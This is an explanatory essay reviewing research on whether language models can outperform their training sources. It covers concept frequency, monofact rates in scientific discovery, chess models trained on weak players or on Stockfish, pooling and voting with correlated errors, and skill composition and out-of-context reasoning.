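If superhuman examples are rare, it matters how much a model learns from only a few examples. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured this for 34 models that classify, retrieve or generate images. They listed 4,029 concepts from standard tests, such as kinds of fish or aircraft, and counted the training pictures whose image and caption both matched each concept. Performance on a concept rose linearly with the logarithm of that count.

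For example, if a model recognises a bird species 40 per cent of the time after 1,000 pictures and 50 per cent of the time after 10,000, the trend predicts 60 per cent after 100,000. The second gain of ten points therefore takes 90,000 more pictures, compared with 9,000 for the first. Udandarao and colleagues tested whether models did better on common concepts only because the training data held near-copies of the test pictures. They removed the 50 million pictures most similar to those in the tests from a set of 200 million, and the trend remained.

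For language models, the closest successor is by Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from broad fields to very narrow ones, and an automated system checked whether the references existed and had the right details. The quality score, which runs from 0 to 1, followed

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

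where P is the number of weights in the model, S is the number of published works on the topic, α, β and γ are fitted constants, and σ is an S-shaped curve that levels off near 0 and 1. Model size and topic size together explained 60 per cent of the variation among the 16 models used for the fit. On a straight-line version of the fit, ten times as many works on a topic added about 0.08 to the score. Within Meta's Llama family, ten times as many weights added about 0.22. So a larger model can make up for rarity to some extent.

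However, S is an indirect measure of what the models read. A topic with more publications also has more separate facts to learn, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects. Other researchers have tracked individual facts through training. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) measures how recall of a fact varies with the number of times a model has seen it. *LMEnt* (2025) confirms that models recall frequent facts better, but finds that frequency alone does not determine which facts they learn and forget.

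A count of the sentences that state a fact is an imperfect measure of what a model can learn about it, and retraining experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues support this. Their Wikipedia model scored 20.5 per cent on the facts that its corpus supported. When they deleted the sentences linking the two halves of each fact and retrained the model, the score fell by only 3.2 points. The filter probably missed some supporting sentences, and a model can sometimes pick the right option because it is the most likely answer of its type.

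These studies suggest that a model will recall a rare superhuman result poorly unless it is very large. But they mostly test models on things that appear in the training data, and surpassing the best people requires being right about things that don't.

### Facts that appear once

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) relate that ability to the monofact rate. This is the number of monofacts, or statements that appear exactly once in a training set, divided by the number of documents.

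The theory starts from a result that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 30 of them belong to species recorded only once. Good's estimate of the chance that the next bird will belong to a new species is 30/100. Many single sightings suggest that many species remain unseen. Statisticians call the total probability of everything still unseen the missing mass.

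In 2024 the computer scientists Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala applied this to language models. They call a model calibrated if, across statements to which it gives the same probability, that probability matches their average true frequency. If 30 per cent of the documents contain monofacts, a calibrated model has to put about 30 per cent of its probability on statements absent from its training data. If nearly all of those statements are false and the data doesn't indicate which are true, as Kalai and Vempala assumed, almost all of that 30 per cent goes to hallucinations.

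In science the data often does give hints, so Uzunoglu and colleagues add a "frontier" of unseen statements, each of which has a chance between α and β of being true given the data. Discoveries are the true statements on this frontier. Leaving out terms for calibration error and sample size, which are small if the model is well calibrated and the training set large, the bounds are

α(1 − ρ) × monofact rate ≤ expected probability of a discovery ≤ β × monofact rate

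where ρ is the share of the model's unseen output that falls outside the frontier. With a monofact rate of 0.3, α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, the probability of a discovery lies between 1.5 and 15 per cent. Both bounds rise with the monofact rate. So does the room for hallucination, because many statements on the frontier are false. In practice α and β are hard to estimate, so the theory predicts a direction more than a number.

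The experiments used fine-tuned versions of two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it. In the materials task, the model receives a list of chemical elements, some target properties and the positions of the atoms in the crystal, but not which element each atom is. It has to give the exact formula. The training materials came from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project, a public database, and the test materials had formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 copy. In the genomics task, the model receives a sequence of 200 DNA bases and has to name the single edit that produces given changes in gene activity in three types of human cell.

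In these experiments, a monofact for materials is a chemical system (a set of elements) that occurs only once in the training set. Water (H₂O) and hydrogen peroxide (H₂O₂) belong to the same system, so the hydrogen-oxygen system is not a monofact in a training set that contains both. For DNA, a monofact is a sequence that shares no more than 150 bases with any other training sequence. Uzunoglu and colleagues built training sets of equal size in which the share of monofacts ranged from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. The models first trained on 10,000 materials or 20,000 DNA sequences, and then on 4,000 more examples with written reasoning.

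Success rose with the monofact rate in both tasks and for both models. After the second stage, gpt-oss-20b found the right formula in at least one of 16 attempts for 21.3 per cent of the test materials at a monofact rate of 0, 22.5 per cent at 0.5 and 27.8 per cent at 1. Most of the gain came above a rate of 0.5. Without the atomic positions, the scores were lower but the gain was almost the same, at 6.7 points instead of 6.5. When the model was allowed to reason for longer, its scores were higher and still rose with the monofact rate.

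When gpt-oss-20b trained on the second-stage data three or five times instead of once, its calibration worsened most at high monofact rates, and success no longer rose with the monofact rate. The theory predicts this, since calibration error lowers the guaranteed minimum. Monofacts from genomics helped with materials only when the model also trained on materials.

The theory explains the main result less well than it first appears to, because it concerns the distribution from which the training data came, and the newer test materials differ from that distribution. On the test materials, 98 to 99 per cent of the model's answers were formulas absent from its training set at every monofact rate, so that share could hardly grow. As the rate rose, a larger proportion of these new formulas were correct. On held-out materials from the older database, new formulas became more common at higher rates,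 and both discoveries and hallucinations increased, as the theory predicts.

A high monofact rate might also help simply because the training set covers more chemical systems. To rule this out, Uzunoglu and colleagues drew 10,000 examples from a fixed 5,000 systems and varied only how many examples each system had. Success still rose with the monofact rate. But at a rate of zero each system has two examples, while at 40 per cent 4,000 systems have one example each and 1,000 have six. The improvement could come from the systems with six examples as well as from those with one.

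The study also doesn't compare the models with humans, so it shows them going beyond their training data but not beyond experts. The prompt names the elements, which makes the task much narrower than thinking of a new material. When the prompt contained only the elements, success at the highest monofact rate fell from 27.8 to 13.9 per cent. The database records results but not how anyone reached them. Claude Opus 5, another model, wrote the reasoning after being given the correct answer. In one published example, the reasoning goes through several ways of balancing the electric charges until one fits the formula.

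### Whether the two findings conflict

Studies of frequency find that models do better on concepts that appear more often in their training data. Uzunoglu and colleagues find that models do better when more of the chemical systems in their training data appear only once. These findings are compatible because the studies measure success on different things. Suppose a developer can train on only 10,000 examples. Ten examples of iron oxides should help the model with iron oxides more than one would, but those ten could instead have covered ten different systems. In Uzunoglu and colleagues' study, 72 per cent of the test materials belonged to systems that were absent from training. For those materials, ten examples of one system may help less than one example from each of ten systems.

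These monofacts, the chemical systems that appear once, are largely rare combinations of common elements. Iron, oxygen and phosphorus each occur in many systems, and both models' pretraining data presumably included a good deal of chemistry. If the elements themselves were rare, the frequency results suggest that the model would perform badly on them, and single examples might then help little. An experiment could test this by varying the frequency of elements and the frequency of systems separately.

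The materials result is mildly encouraging for superhuman performance. It suggests that a model can use a wide range of individual results to find others, even when nobody has recorded how any of them was found. But for more than 70 per cent of the test materials, none of the 16 attempts produced the correct formula.

### What outsiders cannot check

The companies that build the strongest models do not publish their training data. Ruis and colleagues could trace training documents because most of the team worked at Cohere, but outsiders cannot repeat the analysis on the same corpus. Smith and colleagues had to count publications instead of training documents. Uzunoglu and colleagues controlled the fine-tuning data but not the pretraining data, so they relied on pretraining cutoff dates to keep the test materials new to the models. A formula can appear in a journal before it reaches a database,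 so some test materials may still have been in the pretraining data, though the base models predicted the files describing the test materials less accurately than those describing the training materials.

Open models such as Olmo 3 avoid this problem, as do models trained on deliberately limited text, but neither kind is among the strongest. When a leading model produces a proof that no mathematician had found, people outside the company can search the public literature for it, but not private data, licensed books or text the company generated with earlier models.

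Because training data is kept secret, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, compared models instead of reading their data. They fine-tuned 90 models to follow instructions and found that a model's performance on a task correlated with how well its base model did when prompted with worked examples. From this they suggest that pretraining data limits what the tuned model can do. The correlation shows that much of a tuned model's ability was there before tuning, but not where the limit lies, because two models can succeed and fail on the same tasks for reasons other than their data, such as their size. The study also tuned its models on example answers, so its result does not cover models that learn by reinforcement from their own attempts.

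## Models that outperform the many sources they imitate

To get around the secrecy of training data, some researchers write their own data or use public records of chess games between rated players. They know how good each source is, so they can check whether a model that only imitates those sources outscores the best of them. Several models have done so. How much a model improves on its sources depends largely on whether they make different mistakes or the same ones.

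### Why a faithful imitator is only an average

Zhang and colleagues define transcendence for a group of k experts, where "expert" means any source of training data, however weak. Expert i gives answer y to question x with probability fᵢ(y|x). Each training question goes to one expert at random, and all experts have the same chance of getting it. A reward r(x, y) measures how good an answer is, and R(f) is the average reward on a set of test questions for anyone who answers according to f. The trained model f̂ transcends its sources if

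R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ)

The model therefore has to beat the best expert's overall score.

The analysis assumes unlimited data and a learner that can fit any function. The training penalty is then lowest when the model gives each answer its average probability across the experts:

f̂(y|x) = [f₁(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)] / k

A model that samples its answers from this average gets the average of the experts' scores, as in the argument for a ceiling. The first proposition is that such a model never transcends its sources, because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it.

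The proof depends on all experts being equally likely to answer any given question. If experts mostly answer the questions they are good at, the better answers get more weight, and the model may beat every expert even when it samples from its unmodified probabilities.

### Favouring the most probable answer

A user can also change how the model samples. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. Below 1, the more probable answers become more likely and the rest less likely. In the limit as T approaches zero, the model always gives its most probable answer.

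Suppose a model gives the best move in some chess position a probability of 0.4 and gives six different blunders 0.1 each. At a sampling temperature of T = 0.5, the best move's probability rises to 0.16 / (0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or about 73 per cent. At T = 0.25 it is about 98 per cent. If every player in the training data finds the best move 40 per cent of the time, the model now finds it far more often than any of them.

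Now suppose that the position contains a well-known trap. Half the players make the same blunder, 40 per cent find the best move and 10 per cent play something else. Lowering the temperature then makes the model worse:

| Temperature | Best move, with six separate blunders | Best move, with one shared blunder | The shared blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 38% | 60% |
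| 0.25 | 98% | 29% | 71% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Low-temperature sampling acts as a vote among the sources, and the answer with the most support wins. Zhang and colleagues call it a majority vote, but an answer can win with less than half the support, as the best move does in the first case with 40 per cent.

Their second proposition states when the vote is enough. The model transcends its sources at every sufficiently low temperature if, and only if, always choosing the most probable answer would beat the best expert. (Their temperature formula differs from the one above, but both pick the same answer as T approaches zero, which is all that the proof needs.)

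They then prove that this condition holds in two special cases. In the first, a single expert knows the right answer but sometimes answers at random. The right answer is still the most probable one, so the model can beat its only source by choosing it. This is consistent with Cunningham's result that a computer cannot beat a lone author, because that author's errors came from missing observations rather than chance.

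In the other case, each expert is always right in one subject and guesses at random in the rest. With five experts, five equally common subjects and ten possible answers to each question, the right answer gets a probability of 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/10 = 0.28, and each wrong answer gets 0.08. A model that always gives its most probable answer is therefore always right, although each expert is right only 28 per cent of the time. Both proofs assume that errors are spread at random, so they don't rule out the trap in the table.

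### Learning chess from weak players

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with 50 million parameters (adjustable weights) each. They used about a billion games that people played on the chess website Lichess between January and October 2023. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300 and a third from those up to 1500. On this kind of scale, a player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95 per cent against them.

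The models, called ChessFormers, received each game as a string of moves followed by the result. They received no board, rules or player ratings. Each then played 100 games against the chess program Stockfish at each of three settings, rated about 1550, 1840 and 2140. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though one passage of the paper gives a rating closer to 1450 for the model capped at 1000. Both models surpassed their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its cap.

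Zhang and colleagues also looked at where the improvement came from. They took 100 games that the model trained on the weakest players played at a temperature of 0.001, and compared each move with 100 alternatives sampled at a temperature of 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the lower temperature raised the average chance of winning from 37.8 to 40.0 per cent. The gain was small in most positions but exceeded five percentage points in some. This fits the idea that amateurs play reasonably until they blunder, and blunder in different ways, so a vote removes many of the blunders.

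The researchers attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. For positions that occurred more than 100 times, they measured how widely the players' choices varied, and found less variety in the datasets with higher rating caps. They argue that a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that this doesn't hold between 1500 and 2000. The faults of a player rated 1500 are more likely to be gaps in understanding that others at the same level share.

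This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The evidence comes from only three datasets, and common positions occur mainly in the opening and the endgame. Stronger players may also vary less simply because more of them find the good move, so the lower variety could reflect their skill without being why the model failed. Another possible explanation is that a network of this size that cannot see the board might not play much better than about 1500, where both successful models ended up, whatever it learned from. Training the same network on games between much stronger players would help distinguish these explanations.

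A rating of 1500 is also far from expert play. Lichess gives newcomers that rating before their first game, and grandmasters are rated more than a thousand points higher. A vote can only return a move that many of the voters already favour, and Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

Lower temperatures also helped several existing language models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. This shows that the models' random errors made them less accurate, but it does not show transcendence, because nobody compared the models with the people who wrote their training data.

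### Learning chess from a strong program

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) instead gave their chess models direct examples of superhuman judgement. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess program at the time, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. Their dataset, ChessBench, contains 15.3 billion of these estimates. At 50 milliseconds each, they would take one computer process about 24 years to produce.

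The largest model, a transformer with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates. It chose each move by predicting the value of every legal move and playing the highest-valued one, without searching further ahead. In positions that were already won, it had some help from Stockfish in choosing between winning moves. The model reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It could not have played this well by memorising positions, because almost every game soon reaches a position that is not in the data.

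Against other programs on Lichess, however, the same model was rated only 2299, while Stockfish with the 50-millisecond limit was rated 2713. The model had learned Stockfish's superhuman judgements well enough to compete with grandmasters, but it remained weaker than Stockfish itself. Ruoss and colleagues do not know whether a larger model would close the gap, and they think this kind of training is unlikely to take a model far beyond the program that supplied the labels.

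ChessFormer outperformed its sources, although it plays only like an ordinary amateur. The ChessBench model plays like a grandmaster but is still weaker than its source, Stockfish. One likely reason it falls short is that Stockfish's errors are not random enough to cancel out in a vote. With only 50 milliseconds, Stockfish probably misjudges similar positions in similar ways, so the model can learn those errors too.

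The ChessBench results also give reason for caution about ratings. The same model's ratings against people and against programs differ by almost 600 points, more than either ChessFormer gained over its cap. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that people and programs rarely play each other, which makes their ratings hard to compare, and that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. Zhang and colleagues compared ratings earned against Stockfish with ratings that people earned against each other, so the exact size of ChessFormer's advantage is uncertain, although they did set Stockfish's ratings by having it play programs that imitate people. The benefit of lowering the temperature does not depend on this comparison, because the opponents were the same at every temperature.

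### Many sources who each know a little

Chess records do not show what each player knew. To fully control what each source knew, Abreu and colleagues invented a world of about 25,000 people, places and other entities, connected by about 54,500 facts, such as that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss. Because the names are fictional, a model cannot have learned these facts in pretraining. The researchers then simulated sources, each with its own partly correct version of the facts, had them write short paragraphs about the entities, and fine-tuned a model on those paragraphs.

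They used this world to study three ways of beating every source. The first, skill denoising, cancels out the independent errors of many sources, as ChessFormer appears to have done. Each source had the same share of the facts and filled each gap with a random entity of the same type, such as the wrong country. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, was trained on 100 sources that each had only 20 per cent of the facts. It answered over 80 per cent of the questions correctly at zero temperature, but at a temperature of 1 its accuracy stayed close to that of the sources.

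The model can learn the right answer even though most of what it read was false, because on a typical fact about 20 of the 100 sources agree on the right answer, while the other 80 are spread over many wrong ones. The number of sources matters so much because with only five, on average one has the right answer and the other four may each have a different wrong one, so the right answer doesn't stand out.

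### Sources who write about what they know

When most sources share a misconception, voting gives the wrong answer, but a model can still follow the specialists on each subject, as in the example of the lawyers and cryptographers. Abreu and colleagues call this "skill selection".

For two experts, A and B, they prove that a model can outscore both only if

average of [r_A(x) − r_B(x)] × [g_A(x) − g_B(x)] > 0

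where r_A(x) is A's expected score on question x, g_A(x) is the probability that text about x comes from A, and the average runs over the test questions. In other words, the better expert on a question must tend to be the one who writes more about it.

Suppose two experts work in different fields. Each is right 90 per cent of the time in their own field and 10 per cent in the other's, and each writes 90 per cent of the text in their own field. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each expert scores 50 per cent. A model that imitates the text perfectly scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent. The condition holds because the product is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 in both fields.

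The model does this at a temperature of 1. Zhang and colleagues' first proposition does not rule this out, because the two experts are no longer equally likely to answer each question.

If the specialists write a share s of the text in their own fields, the model scores 0.1 + 0.8s. If each expert writes half the text in both fields, the model scores 50 per cent, no better than either expert. If outsiders write 90 per cent of the text in each field, it scores 18 per cent, far worse than either expert. The model's score therefore depends on how much of the text on a subject comes from people who understand it, and for some popular subjects that share may be small.

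In this example, even a model that learned only from specialists would do no better than the specialist's 90 per cent in each field. To beat that score in any field, it would also have to cancel out some of the specialist's errors.

The condition is also necessary but not sufficient. If A is better than B in both fields and writes most of the text in both, the condition holds, but the model is still a mixture of the two and cannot beat A.

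In the experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas of expertise and varied how closely the sources kept to the areas they knew. Accuracy rose as the sources kept more closely to those areas. With enough sources, accuracy was nearly perfect even when each source knew only 1 per cent of the facts.

The share of false statements in the data depends heavily on how often sources write about things they don't know. Suppose a source knows everything about 1 per cent of the areas and nothing about the rest. If it writes down every fact it knows and makes a false statement about a fifth of those it doesn't, only about 5 per cent of its statements are true.

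However, the simulated errors still appear to be random substitutions, as in the denoising experiment, so voting may have contributed to the high scores. The experiment therefore does not show how well selection works by itself when the non-experts all believe the same falsehood.

### Questions that no source could answer

In both of those experiments, at least some sources knew each answer, but in the third, none did. Abreu and colleagues asked questions that need two facts, such as who heads the government of the place where Glimmerhold died. One source knew that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss and another knew who governed it, but none knew both. They call success on such questions skill generalisation. Cunningham's computer did something similar when it combined Anna's and Ben's observations.

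This time they trained a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 on 6 million paragraphs of single facts and 80,000 two-step facts in which both steps lay within one source's knowledge. The two-step facts taught it the form of the question. The model learned the single facts almost perfectly, but it correctly answered only 34 per cent of the two-step questions that crossed between sources.

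A model could score 20 per cent on these questions without combining anything, by naming the entity of the right type that appeared most often with the second relation (in the example above, the most frequently mentioned head of government). The real gain over the sources is therefore smaller than it appears from the 34 per cent figure, but it is still a gain.

Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples in training. Rewording the paragraphs of single facts raised accuracy to 37 per cent, while rewording the two-step examples had no effect. Letting the model write down the intermediate answer first produced the largest improvement, raising accuracy above 60 per cent.

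When the model writes "Galadron Abyss" before naming its ruler, it splits a question that no source could answer into two that different sources could. Abreu and colleagues point out that this reduces generalisation to selection. The model still failed on many of the questions that combined facts, even though it knew nearly all the individual facts.

They also offer a simple argument for why a network might learn to combine facts. Answering two-step questions from memory takes one entry for every two-step example, whereas combining facts takes one entry for every single fact, plus the equivalent of a fixed number of entries for the procedure that combines them. If training favours the simpler solution, the network should start to combine facts once the two-step examples outnumber the single facts by more than that fixed number.

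The experiment used 80,000 two-step examples and about 54,500 single facts. Unless the fixed overhead was very large, the argument predicts much better results than 34 per cent. The argument treats a network as a choice between two lookup tables, and a real network is evidently more complicated.

These are small models in an artificial world, and all the answers follow from two short sentences. Abreu and colleagues also note that their framework leaves out what they call skill discovery, probably the most important case for superhuman performance.

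### When the sources share a mistake

The propositions assume that training copies the frequencies in the data exactly. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether real networks do this when right and wrong answers are equally common. The networks learned from 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. A network that copied frequencies would give half its probability to the correct solution and half to the possible incorrect ones combined.

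When the errors in the training data were random, a network with 86 million parameters assigned 59 per cent of the probability to the correct solutions. When the errors for each type of problem followed a single false rule, the correct solutions got 49 per cent, so the network did not favour them. At zero temperature, networks of this size solved 53 per cent of new problems after training on random errors and 36 per cent after training on the false rules.

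Training can therefore favour the truth slightly when the errors have no pattern, even without lowering the sampling temperature. But when the errors follow a rule that the network can learn, the truth has no such advantage, and the network favours whichever solution is more frequent in training. When false rules accounted for 60 per cent of the solutions in training, the networks preferred the false solution in 72 per cent of comparisons. At 80 per cent, they preferred it in 90 per cent.

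The 59 per cent figure calls for some caution. Smaller networks showed no such preference on the same data, and the truth was preferred to one kind of single-rule error. Krestnikov also withdrew several claims from an earlier version of the paper after finding that a common way of measuring these preferences greatly exaggerates them. But the contrast between random errors and false rules reappeared in networks with up to 3 billion parameters.

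In *REALM*, Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) show that the number of available wrong answers can determine whether pooling works. They simulated three annotators labelling training questions, with one label per question. One annotator was right 90 per cent of the time and the other two were each right 10 per cent, so only about 37 per cent of the labels were correct.

On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge with two options per question, all the incorrect labels fall on the one wrong option. A language model fine-tuned on these labels scored 26 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for the same model fine-tuned on the true answers. On OpenBookQA, a science test with four options, the incorrect labels are split three ways, so each wrong option gets about 21 per cent of the labels and the right answer is still the most common. The model scored 61 per cent on this test, compared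 with 72 per cent after training on the true answers.

Ghiasvand and colleagues then had the model estimate how reliable each annotator was as it trained. Their method treats the probability of a label as

βᵢ × (the model's probability for that label) + (1 − βᵢ) / K

where βᵢ is the estimated reliability of annotator i and K is the number of options. Labels from an annotator with a low βᵢ then have little effect on the model. With this change, accuracy on PIQA rose from 26 to 76 per cent, although the model never saw which labels were correct.

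The model could hardly have learned whom to trust from the labels alone. On two-option questions, an annotator who is wrong 90 per cent of the time is as consistent as one who is right 90 per cent of the time, and the unreliable annotators were in the majority. Presumably the reliable annotator's labels matched the model's existing knowledge more often, and training built on that.

The method also requires knowing who wrote each label. Much text on the web does not clearly identify its author, and ordinary pretraining makes no explicit estimate of how reliable each author is. The method was tested on real labels of whether Wikipedia comments were toxic, from a pool that the researchers had filled with the most and the least reliable workers. It scored 73 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for training on every label and 67 per cent for taking a majority vote before training. Taking a vote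 can therefore be worse than leaving the disagreements in the data.

### Votes among models

If one model's errors survive low-temperature sampling, an obvious next step is to ask several models and take a vote. The benefit again depends on whether they make different errors. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent voters that a group of n correlated voters is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

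where γ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten independent ones, and no number of extra voters can raise the figure above ten. The formula describes how far chance can sway the vote. Questions on which the group as a whole leans towards the wrong answer stay wrong however many voters join.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), a study of 28 models on four tasks, notes that language models often err on the same cases, whereas the usual guarantees for majority voting assume independent errors. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested three models that decide how prediction markets should settle. Each was right about 82 per cent of the time. A majority vote would have been right about 91 per cent of the time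 if their errors had been independent, but it achieved only 83 per cent. Often all three had relied on the same ambiguous or misleading evidence.

A majority vote can even do worse than the best model taking part. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84 per cent, while the best single model scored 91 per cent. When several models got a question wrong, on average 87 per cent of them chose the same wrong option.

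At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. The paper concludes that the group "knows" the answer but that voting cannot recover it, which overstates the evidence. If each question had four options, at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right about 98.7 per cent of the time.

Adding models that make different errors helps more than adding similar ones. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) trained a program to combine the forecasts of 15 models. The weight it gave each model depended much more on how different the model's errors were from the others' than on its accuracy.

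Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, had small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google estimate the number of discs in a jar from a photograph. Averaging the three estimates reduced the error, and letting the models discuss the question until they agreed reduced it further. Groups of copies of a single model gained nothing from discussion.

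Pooling may also become less useful as models improve. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites two 2025 studies which found that more capable models make more strongly correlated errors. It also describes work in which using the median of 30 attempts by the same model greatly improved weak models' numerical estimates but did not improve the strongest models' estimates. Similarly, ChessFormer made large gains when trained on the weakest players' games but none when trained on games by players rated up to 1500. If this pattern holds more widely, averaging will help least when the sources are already close to the best human level. Surpassing that level would then depend on combining what the sources know or discovering something new.

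## Combining facts and skills that never appear together in training

A model must combine facts and skills that no source combined if it is to do better than a vote among its sources. This matters most where direct examples are scarce, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of facts and skills.

### More combinations than a corpus can show

There are about 41 billion ways to choose four skills out of 1,000. A corpus of ten billion short passages, each using a different set of four skills, would still miss about three quarters of these combinations. Real writing covers far fewer because people keep reusing familiar ones. A model could therefore learn most combinations only if it could combine skills freely, and then it would just need enough examples of each of the 1,000 skills.

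Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, gave a reason to expect that large models can combine skills that never appear together in training. They started from scaling laws, formulas fitted to past training runs that predict how far a model's average error in predicting text falls as its size and training data grow. These laws don't predict which passages a larger model will understand better. But if each passage draws on a random handful of skills, as Arora and Goyal assumed, an improvement on almost any large group of passages must be spread over most skills and most combinations of them.

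A simplified calculation shows how the number of skills a model can combine grows with its size. Suppose a model misunderstands 10 per cent of passages. A pair of passages uses about twice as many skills as one, and if errors are independent, the model misunderstands at least one passage in 19 per cent of pairs. A larger model that misunderstands 5 per cent of passages fails on about 10 per cent of pairs, so it can combine twice as many skills as the smaller model with about the same reliability. On Arora and Goyal's assumptions, this doubling happens roughly every time the model becomes ten times larger.

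However, real text does not mix skills at random. Metaphors, for example, are common in poems and rare in tax law. The theory also does not specify what combining skills involves. Many useful combinations require using the result of one step as the starting point for another, which is harder than understanding two passages side by side.

### Writing to order

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea into a test. It uses 101 language skills that appear on Wikipedia, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (the argument "if P then Q; P; therefore Q"), and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing. The test picks k skills and one topic at random, and the model must write a few sentences on the topic using all the skills. A second model awards a point for each skill, plus points for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit. When asked to combine self-serving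 bias, metaphor, a statistical syllogism and everyday physics in a text about duelling, GPT-4 wrote as a boastful duellist whose victory was "as certain as an object's fall to the ground".

Most models struggled to combine even three skills, while GPT-4 did reasonably well with five. There are about 79 million ways to choose five of the 101 skills, and nearly 8 billion ways to choose five skills and a topic. Yu, Kaur and colleagues used the frequency of the skills and topics in ordinary text to estimate how often GPT-4 produced new combinations. They estimated that at least a third of its correct answers with five skills, and most of those with six, used a combination absent from its training data. They could only estimate this because OpenAI has not published the data.

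A new combination of skills is not necessarily difficult. The researchers could answer four-skill questions themselves, though they took more than seven minutes per question on average. The test shows that models can combine skills in ways absent from their training data, but not that they can surpass people.

Smaller models can learn to combine skills from examples. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B-Chat on about 14,000 short texts by GPT-4. The texts with two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical skills. The researchers then tested the model on combinations of other skills, such as logic and common sense:

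| Training texts | Two skills | Three skills | Four skills | Five skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| One skill each | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| One or two skills | 75% | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| One, two or three skills | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |

The model had trained on each of the tested skills separately in the single-skill texts, but this barely helped it to combine three. Texts that combined other skills helped much more, which suggests that the model learned something about combining skills in general. But the gains shrank quickly as the number of skills rose, and the examples came from a stronger model that could already do the task.

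A model can also score low because it lacks one of the skills it is asked to combine. *Skill Neologisms* (2026), which uses the same test with GPT-5 as the grader, found that a Llama model with 3 billion parameters had low accuracy on modus ponens and statistical syllogisms even when each was tested alone.

### Naming a city from its distances

In Skill-Mix, the prompt names every skill and gives a definition and an example of each. Out-of-context reasoning is harder because the model has to draw a conclusion from information that was in its training data but is not in the prompt. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces the idea to a 2023 experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on statements that a fictional chatbot, Pangolin, speaks German. When a prompt addressed the model as Pangolin, it replied in German.

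Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, went further by never stating the fact. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between known cities and five places with names such as "City 50337", one of which was Paris. No single training example contains enough information to identify the city. A distance from Sydney puts it on a large circle, a distance from another city leaves two possible points, and a third distance usually shows which point is correct. To prevent the model from copying a nearby city, the researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and added noise to the distances.

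When asked which city "City 50337" and the other labels stood for, the fine-tuned models gave the right name 56 per cent of the time. They also put a probability of 57 per cent on the right local food when the other options came from neighbouring countries. The prompts contained no distances, and the models answered without writing out any reasoning. The same study included four other tasks:

| Task | What a training example shows | What the model has to work out | Result for GPT-3.5 |
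|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | One input and output of a function with a meaningless name | The definition of the function | Right for most simple functions, weaker on more complicated ones |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs of one of two functions, without a name | Both functions | Poor, but above the baseline |
| Coins | One flip of a named coin | How often the coin lands heads | Low accuracy, though the answers differed in the right direction |
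| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s is odd or even | The hidden values | 80 per cent probability on the right values |

A learner needs at least 122 flips to tell, with 90 per cent confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. The models' probabilities reflected the right bias in 22 of 24 cases, so the models must have combined information from many examples. GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks on which the researchers trained both. GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt instead of training it on them.

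Combining two newly learned functions was much harder. The researchers also trained the model on examples that combined eight of the functions, then asked it to combine others. It beat the baseline by only 6 per cent when it had to apply one function to the result of another, and by 20 per cent when it had to add or subtract functions.

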